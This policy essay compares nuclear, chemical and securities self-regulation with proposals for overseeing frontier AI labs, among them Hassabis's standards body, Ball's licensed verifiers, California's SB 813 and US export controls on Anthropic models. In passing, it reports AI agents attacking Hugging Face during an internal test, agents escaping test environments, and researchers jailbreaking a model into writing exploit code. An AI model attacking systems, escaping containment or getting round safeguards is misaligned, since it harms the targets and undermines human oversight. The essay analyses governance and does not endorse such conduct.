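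Bad grades also cost utilities money. They insured their plants against damage and lost output through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which had access to the grades and charged top-rated sites less. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight and would probably have lost its coverage.

INPO could also afford good inspectors. It matched industry salaries, which government agencies usually can't do, and charged each utility according to the number of reactors it owned. Its 2010 budget of $99 million came to a little under $1 million per reactor.

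### Peach Bottom

INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom, a plant run by Philadelphia Electric. In December 1984, its inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance", according to a chronology by the local campaign group TMIA. INPO sent more inspectors and letters, but the problems continued, and some employees slept on the job. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was slow too. One of its inspectors saw an operator dozing at the controls in 1985, but the NRC did not order a shutdown until March 31, 1987.

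The company's first response to the order did not acknowledge how deep the problems went. On January 11, 1988, INPO (1988) wrote confidentially to a special committee of the company's board about "serious performance problems" at the plant and at headquarters. INPO's president, Zack Pate, argued that a planned reorganization would fail because it kept most of the same managers in key jobs. TMIA reports that the company's president resigned on February 3 after INPO's criticism. In April the company submitted a fuller plan with new managers. NRC staff attributed the change to "considerable prodding" by the NRC and outside organizations.

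INPO's share of the credit is uncertain. The oil-spill commission believed INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Lando Zech, the NRC's chairman at the time, attributed it to an investigation, which found that operators were inattentive and managers had not corrected them. INPO clearly helped force out the managers, but it had privately warned the company for 27 months before the shutdown, and the managers kept their jobs until the plant was closed and losing money.

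American nuclear plants improved over the following decades, with far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, for example. Rees, who drew on well over one hundred interviews, gives INPO much of the credit. But nobody can measure its contribution precisely, because every utility joined at about the same time, leaving no outsiders for comparison. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized some INPO inspections as too lenient and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

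### A code without inspectors

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a safety and environmental program called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its members, about 180 companies, produced most of the industry's output.

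Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but no limits on pollution. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association, and nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for this when Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the program in the late 1990s.

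In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

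Large, well-known companies and companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, but that test was weak because few companies did either during the period. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but the improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members.

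A simple comparison like this can mislead. If companies joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and hoped for help, they would have lagged behind without the program too. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. In an earlier draft, they illustrate the approach with Dow Chemical. Pressure from regulators at a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, and membership then also covers its plant in Louisiana. That pressure doesn't directly change what the Louisiana plant emits, so emissions there can help show the effect of membership.

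The study found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so joining offset roughly four years of reductions. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread between a company's plants. If it did spread, for example from a plant in New Jersey to one in Louisiana, the program would look better than it was, so a failure of this assumption can't explain the higher emissions.

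King and Lenox suggested that membership might make a company dirtier because it works like insurance. A member accused of causing damage can point to the code as proof that it took care. If the public can't tell which members follow the code, a careless company gets the same protection as a careful one and has less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

The evidence on accidents is more favorable, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. A likely reason for the benefit is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas routine emissions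 mostly harm other people, so companies had reason to use their competitors' safety advice even if nobody checked.

### Adding outside certification

The chemical industry responded to King and Lenox that it had already replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security program with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed outside certification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the program.

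The results of certification were disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the program from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Certification may have had an effect too small to detect, and companies that had already prevented many accidents had fewer left to prevent. But a certifier can also confirm that a company has a good management system without confirming that it pollutes less, whereas the auditors in Gujarat measured the smoke directly.

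### Why the nuclear version worked better

In both industries, public anger at one company threatened all the others, so shared exposure alone can't explain the difference. King and Lenox point out that the chemical makers were protecting their reputation, which a trade association can defend by changing people's opinions without changing the plants. The association had long worked to shield its members from regulation. In offshore drilling, the American Petroleum Institute likewise both set the standards and served as the industry's main lobbyist. Industry representatives told the oil-spill commission that its safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which nearly every driller could already meet.

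The nuclear industry was also small enough for all its chief executives to meet in one room. Its inspectors could see inside the plants, and its insurer charged utilities more for bad grades. Utilities rarely competed for the same customers, so an engineer who helped another company's plant was usually not helping a competitor. And if a utility ignored INPO, the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could close its plant. We can't tell from two cases how much each of these conditions mattered, because the chemical industry lacked all of them. Peach Bottom is the best evidence that the regulator mattered, since the warnings stayed the same and the managers left only after the shutdown. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care for the Criminology Research Council, similarly concluded that most companies may comply voluntarily only if the minority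 that would otherwise free-ride is forced to comply.

### Which conditions hold for frontier labs

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical makers in the 1990s | Frontier labs in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Yes for disasters, less for routine pollution | Only partly so far |
| Few members | 26 utilities | About 180 companies | A handful in the US, but also rivals in China |
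| Little competition for customers | Yes | No | No |
| Inspectors with access | Yes | No | Partly, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Penalties | Peer pressure and insurance costs | Expulsion, which nobody had suffered | Mainly damage to reputation |
| A regulator that can shut down operations | Yes | Not for breaking the code | No US licensing system |

AI labs are few in number, as nuclear utilities were, but they lack the shared exposure to accidents that made utilities police one another. The American nuclear industry did not expand for more than three decades after Three Mile Island, whereas OpenAI released a stronger model less than two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A much worse AI accident could frighten the public enough to threaten every lab, but the utilities also formed INPO only after an accident, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of pacing.

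Labs and utilities differ even more in how they compete for customers. In the two-lab example, a lab gains 2 by racing while its rival paces, partly because it wins customers. A utility that cut corners saved some money but could not take a neighbor's customers, so suppose it gained only 0.5. If the chance of detection is 50%, a fine just above 1 would deter the utility, but deterring the lab would take a fine above 4. INPO's mild penalties would therefore not be enough for the labs. If rival labs agreed on stronger penalties, they would run into the same competition law that threatens their slowdown talks. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules also limited what the chemical association could do to its members.

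AI labs could not easily copy INPO's inspection teams, because about two-thirds of each team came from other utilities. When the oil-spill commission considered an INPO for drilling, a federal regulator warned that companies might not want competitors to see their technology. Anthropic won't show its models' architecture even to METR, which has no product to sell. Evaluators who don't work for a rival lab are more realistic, though recruiting and keeping experts would require salaries close to what labs pay.

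A good grade is also harder to define for an AI lab than for a nuclear plant. The country's reactors used a few known designs, so inspectors could compare a plant with dozens of similar ones. Frontier models change every few months, and Anthropic sometimes could not tell whether a model had crossed the company's own biology threshold. The first grades could cover things outsiders can already check, such as whether test environments are cut off from the internet and how quickly staff respond to alarms. Insurers could use these grades to set a lab's premiums without judging whether its models are aligned.

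No American law requires a lab to have a license to train or run a model, so an AI version of INPO would have no regulator like the NRC to turn to if a lab ignored it. The oil-spill commission suggested making membership of a safety institute a condition of offshore drilling, which the government could do because it controls access to the seabed. Washington could similarly require any lab that sells to federal agencies to join the AI institute. That would give the institute some leverage, but a lab could avoid joining by giving up its federal contracts, whereas a utility cannot run a reactor without the NRC's permission.

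INPO also kept its grades secret. This probably made plant staff more candid, but people living near Peach Bottom did not see INPO's warnings while the plant kept running. INPO notified the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant. A confidential body for AI labs would need a firm version of that rule, requiring it to tell the government about any danger not resolved by a set deadline.

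## Private rule-makers under public supervision: an industry standards body and licensed verifiers

The nuclear industry's inspectors were backed by a public regulator that could close a plant. Two proposals would build a similar partnership for AI. Under one, the labs would fund a single standards body overseen by a federal agency. Under the other, government would license private verifiers that compete for clients and check AI developers against safety requirements. California enacted a much weaker version of the licensing idea in September 2026.

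### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a self-regulatory organization in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 14, 2026). An industry runs or funds such a body to set and enforce rules for itself, usually under a public regulator. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American securities brokers. The labs would pay most of the cost, which would be high because the body would have to buy computing power for large tests and hire people the labs also want. Hassabis told Axios that the board would have an independent majority, plus seats for industry, government and open-source developers (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

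The body would choose benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". The rules could then cover every model at that level, including foreign models and those whose weights anyone can download. Start-ups and universities would be exempt until their models reached that level, so the barrier to entry would be much lower than under a license that every developer needs.

Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for models that deceive people or try to get around their safeguards. They would update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter. The body would at first consult the labs when designing its tests, but Hassabis wants it to later develop its own and keep them secret, since a lab that knows the questions can train a model to answer them.

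Labs would initially submit models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as at least 30 days, but in Hassabis's wording 30 days is the maximum, so a lab could submit a model the day before launch and still comply. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

The body would therefore control only the release of models. Hassabis would encourage frontier labs to protect their systems, vet key staff and fund safety research, but he proposes no limit on internal use, even of a model that has failed the review. The only part of the plan that could slow training is a clause allowing the body to coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He doesn't say who would make that decision, what evidence they would need, or what would happen to a lab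 that refused.

The plan was popular with the industry. Kahn lists endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of Block and Box, and favorable comments from Altman and Musk. Even David Sacks, who later accused labs of wanting a cartel, thought the idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power from its first day to block releases.

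Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who runs the safety nonprofit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. The criticism is fair because Hassabis sets no date or criterion for that change. The labs would help design the early tests, and they would have more time before testing became compulsory if those tests took longer to prove reliable.

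### How FINRA controls its members

Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, a private nonprofit. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses brokers and settles disputes. Its more than 3,000 member firms pay fees based on revenue, staff and trading. They also elect some of the governors on its board, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside.

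FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm normally can't keep dealing with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve FINRA's major rule changes, can amend its rules and hears appeals from firms it punishes.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's body at first | Hassabis's body once testing is compulsory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who takes part | Nearly all securities brokers, by law | Labs that volunteer | Any developer of a frontier model for the US market |
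| Who pays | Members | Mostly the labs | Mostly the labs |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion from the business | None specified | Exclusion of a model from the US market |
| Public supervisor | SEC | A federal overseer | A federal overseer |

Critics say FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring brokerages over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are too low and that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. For example, a firm that saved $4 million a year by understaffing its compliance department would still save money if FINRA fined it $10 million every five years, because the fines would average $2 million a year. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, its largest penalty at the time,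 but Robinhood's revenue the year before had been $959 million.

FINRA has also been slow to use its powers. It can label a high-risk brokerage as "restricted" to warn investors, but it labeled no firms in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting used records of complaints and disciplinary cases to identify at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG earns money advising on securities lawsuits, but the records it used are public.

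The best-documented failure happened at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never used odd eighths in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. By quoting only in quarters, dealers kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. Dealers later settled a class action for about $1 billion, and in 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police its members. Outside researchers had exposed the practice using public price data. An AI standards body would keep most of its evidence confidential, so outsiders would have less chance of noticing a similar failure.

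### What a supervised body could legally do

The SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. Kahn writes that it is the only federal agency with such authority, which is a slight overstatement because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees a similar body for futures brokers. Both agencies' authority covers financial firms, so an administration could help set up a voluntary AI body but would probably need legislation from Congress to make membership compulsory.

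Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA wanted to expel, challenged FINRA's powers in court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how much power a private body can exercise without government supervision. A private body that kept a lab's main product off the market would invite the same challenge. A federal agency would have to be able to review the private body's decisions quickly, and would need its own technical staff to do more than approve them automatically.

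Government supervision could also help with the antitrust problem. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged customers fixed commissions for generations. When an investor sued, the Supreme Court ruled in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975) that the commissions were immune from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC power over them. If Congress gave an agency the power to approve a slowdown, the labs might get similar protection. However, the SEC supervised the exchange for about 40 years before ending fixed commissions in 1975, and its supervision protected the price-fixing from antitrust suits.

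Hassabis wanted the body to be running before the end of 2026. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, says that three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would have overseen the new body. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft executive order.

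The White House accord of September 29 has some of the same features but no regulator. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the signatories agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. Each would monitor its own models, hire third-party auditors to check its controls, and have an independent committee of its board review the audits and enforce fixes. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. In early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies had promised to hire the auditors by the end of the year and wanted the oversight committee to meet by January 31, 2027.

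### Ball's exchange of certification for legal protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, would replace the single body with several. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a legislature create a commission to license private verifiers, each of which would publish its own safety and security standards. Developers could choose to have a verifier certify and audit them every year. In return, they would receive a safe harbor from tort liability, so victims couldn't sue them for harm caused by other people misusing their models.

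If a criminal used a certified model to defraud pensioners, the victims could sue the criminal, but they could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the model escaped from the lab and defrauded them without a customer's involvement, they could sue the developer as usual. The shield would therefore not have protected OpenAI from claims over the July attack on Hugging Face.

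Ball argues that lawsuits are a bad way to set AI safety standards because judges and juries have no particular expertise, and a single ruling could set American labs back months in a race with China. He compares AI to the telephone network, where someone who loses money to a phone scam can't sue the phone company, because no one could provide a technology with so many uses if they had to pay for every misuse. But he concedes that phone and power companies are among the most heavily regulated in the country, while developers under his proposal could refuse oversight and keep their ordinary exposure to lawsuits.

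Ball gives two main reasons for having several verifiers. Competition should keep the rules from becoming ever more complicated and expensive, and it would let verifiers try different methods, including using AI to write tests and monitor compliance. The idea draws heavily on a paper about "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Ball points out that Clark co-founded Anthropic.

For pacing, Ball's design has an advantage over pre-release testing because it would regulate the company instead of individual models, so a verifier could also set conditions for using a model internally. Certification could require, for example, that a model pass alignment tests before anyone used it to help build its successor. But the proposal does not require verifiers to include such a rule, and the labs it would slow down most would be less likely to choose a verifier that did.

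### Shopping for the most lenient verifier

If every certificate gives the same legal protection, developers have a reason to choose the one that is easiest to get. If a strict verifier's requirements cost a lab $30 million a year and a lenient one's cost $10 million, the lab saves $20 million a year by choosing the lenient one. Credit ratings had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies to rate those securities and could take their business elsewhere.

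Ball's remedy is to let the commission revoke a verifier's license if one of its clients causes major harm and the commission finds that the verifier was negligent. Revocation removes the liability protection from all of that verifier's clients. Suppose this would cost the lab in the example $150 million in lawsuits and recertification. The lenient verifier is then the better deal only if the lab thinks the chance of revocation in a given year is below about 13% (20 divided by 150).

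The commission might also hesitate to punish so many companies at once, especially if one verifier had certified most of the leading labs. Accounting offers a precedent. After Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the fraudulent energy company Enron, collapsed in 2002, only four firms were left that could audit the largest companies. In 2005 prosecutors let one of them, KPMG, avoid trial over illegal tax shelters by paying $456 million, and many observers thought prosecutors feared losing another firm. The commission could give careful clients a few months to find a new verifier, but that would also make it less risky to pick a lax one.

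Ball also suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge verifiers by outcomes, such as how often their clients' models damage property or injure people. This would be useful for common harms like fraud but much less so for rare disasters. Suppose a strict verifier's client has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lenient verifier's client has a 2% chance. The lenient verifier's client would still have about a 90% chance of going five years without a catastrophe, compared with 95% for the strict verifier's client. Near misses, such as agents escaping from test environments, are more frequent and would show a difference sooner, but only if verifiers reported them honestly.

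By reducing lawsuits, the shield would also remove a source of evidence, because lawsuits force companies to hand over internal documents that can show an auditor ignored a problem. To make up for this, verifiers would need to publish what they found at each developer, and someone else would need to repeat a sample of their tests, as technicians did in Gujarat. Published findings might also help a strict verifier attract clients, since corporate customers could see how far to trust its certificate.

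To keep verifiers independent, Ball suggests requiring staff to sell their stakes in AI companies, limiting the share of staff from the industry, and keeping people who recently worked at frontier labs off verifiers' boards. He also offers weaker versions of the shield, such as one that covers only incidents causing less than $500 million in damage. Above that amount, a court could presume the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

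### What California enacted

California's SB 813 began in 2025 with a similar presumption. The attorney general would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a model had been certified when it injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored the bill.

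*SB 813* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) records that by January 2026, lawmakers had dropped the presumption and replaced the attorney general's certifiers with a plan for a state AI commission. They later dropped the commission too, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the remaining bill on September 9, 2026.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's audit under the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can therefore decide how much weight to give the audit, and the plaintiff does not have to overcome a presumption in the developer's favor.

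Removing the shield took away most of a developer's reason to seek a lenient verifier, or to hire one at all. A developer might still want the credential to reassure customers, but companies could already commission independent tests, as CIO Dive noted.

The law includes only some of the protections against lax verifiers:

- **Payment.** Developers still choose and pay their verifiers. The price must be reasonable by market standards and can't depend on the result.
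- **Suspension.** The agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, security lapses and other failures of conduct. It doesn't have to consider whether models that a verifier assessed later caused harm.
- **Publication.** Verifiers must report each year on their methods and on changes in their governance and funding. They don't have to publish what they found at any developer.

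A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines covered audits as audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general, but it can't stop a developer from releasing a model.

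AB 1405's limits on staff moving between auditors and labs also became weaker. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version has a general ban on relationships that would impair auditors' independence, but it bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are working on the audit. An auditor can therefore give a lab a favorable review and start negotiating for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

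Illinois went further than California, where developers can ignore the verifiers. Its SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, which gives auditors steady work and a reason to build expertise. The requirement also makes the shopping problem more serious, because a company that must buy an audit every year has a reason to look for an easy one.

### Who wanted these laws

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June version of the California bill, lists AI safety groups in support and technology trade associations in opposition. This doesn't fit a simple story of capture, since the trade groups opposed a bill that supposedly served their members. By June, the liability shield, the part most valuable to developers, had been gone for months. The Senate had passed the version with the commission 31–7, and it approved the final text 37–0 on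 August 30, after lawmakers had dropped the commission.

The committee quoted Anthropic as evidence that the industry was moving toward outside evaluation. In 2024 the company said that testing rules should develop gradually, but by June 2026 it wanted mandatory evaluation. Under its proposal, evaluators would receive the unredacted risk report and access to the developer's most capable models, and would have to publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. This is stricter than SB 813, which requires neither evaluation nor published findings. The proposal would cost Anthropic less than it would cost most rivals, because the company already writes risk reports and hosts an evaluator.

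State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presented it as a response to federal inaction, saying in Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. The bill leaves the hardest decisions about independence to the agency, which must consider whether a verifier has any operational dependence on the company it assesses. METR used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR ran on those credits came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If the agency interprets "dependence" strictly, it could exclude METR, one of the most experienced evaluators in the field, unless the state or someone else pays for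 the computing.

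## How Washington has held back models without a statute

California's new agency can't stop a release, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models with a letter. No federal statute gives the government general power to delay a frontier model. Officials instead used export rules designed for other purposes, asked OpenAI to wait, and later collected signatures on a voluntary accord.

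### The order that ruled out licensing

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21. Drafts asked developers to give the government 90 days of early access to their models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Hours before the signing, he called it off, reportedly because David Sacks had raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

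On June 2 he signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Agencies had until August 1 to design, with the developers, a voluntary framework under which a lab can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners.

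The 30-day period is a maximum, as in Hassabis's proposal, and it ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If officials receive a model on August 2, and the lab gives it to partners on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1, officials have 60 days with it before the public launch. Only cyber capabilities determine whether a model is covered, so being unusually good at biology or at deceiving its developers would not qualify it.

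A lab can refuse to take part without breaking any rule. Section 3(c) rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license or approval for new models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, already tested models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says this testing began under the Biden administration and covers risks from hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. Major developers take part under voluntary agreements. CAISI can report its findings but cannot block a release. The new framework may draw on CAISI's work, though the NSA decides which models it covers.

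### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, a week after the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, says the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

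Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company that it needs a license for particular exports without first publishing a rule. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies its legal bases as a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies and a regulation aimed mainly at exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Commerce had sent Nvidia a similar letter in August 2022 to restrict sales of its best AI chips to China, and published a general rule six weeks later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the June letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

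It is unclear whether the export rules covered this situation. A customer in Paris who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether the provider has exported anything. If it hasn't, Commerce may have had no authority over most of the customers who lost access. Testing this in court would have been risky, since a willful violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the law that lets companies challenge arbitrary agency actions.

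Officials acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the exploit task to eight other models and that all of them produced the same demonstration. They included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

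Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and officials may have had a good reason to act. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards could have been an early sign of a broader one, and waiting would have given attackers more time to find it. If this was the government's reasoning, officials left it out of the letter.

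On June 26, Lutnick allowed some organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press reports that the exemption covered named entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

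Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had considered weak enough to justify a global shutdown.

In the settlement, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also assign staff to help with testing, quickly report serious jailbreaks (ways of bypassing safeguards), and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but after the ban Anthropic was offering more than the June 2 order had invited labs to do voluntarily.

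Lutnick then announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any approval requirement. The approval and the order are legally compatible, because the disclaimer limits only one section of the order, and the order leaves agencies' other powers intact. In practice, Anthropic still could not sell the model abroad until an official approved it.

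### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to delay the full public launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI limited access to a small group of vetted partners. According to Nolan, officials had decided that the model's capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic, and OpenAI had to split the release into restricted tiers. By the end of July she had described one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, as newly released, so the delay probably lasted weeks rather than months.

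Neither report mentions a legal order. But OpenAI had just seen Commerce take its rival's best model off the market, which made a request much harder to refuse, even if nobody made a threat.

Altman wrote that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", though he did not object to the testing. The choice of customers matters most when the product finds security flaws. If one bank gets the model in June and a competitor gets it in August, the first has two extra months to repair its systems. Officials may have a sensible reason for the order, such as the first bank's size, but companies will lobby for early access. The partial easing for Mythos 5 raised the same problem, because it helped only the organizations Lutnick had named.

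Neither hold stopped the lab from using its own model. The ban on Anthropic covered its foreign employees for two weeks, but its American employees could legally have kept using Mythos 5 to build its successor. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack on Hugging Face during an internal test at OpenAI. Officials had worried about misuse by people outside the company, and restricting customers could not have prevented that attack.

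### What the accord commits companies to

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

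IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text at length. Each company commits to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including in hacking, biology and chemistry, and that keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
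3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer goes further than the June order because it covers training. But none of the four layers sets a pace for development or requires a company to delay a model with unresolved problems. A board committee could let a company release a model and fix its problems a month later. The text makes "every company" responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which leaves little room for the joint limits Amodei had proposed 17 days earlier.

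Each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or a single testing method. The factories in Gujarat also chose their own auditors, and most of the violations went unreported.

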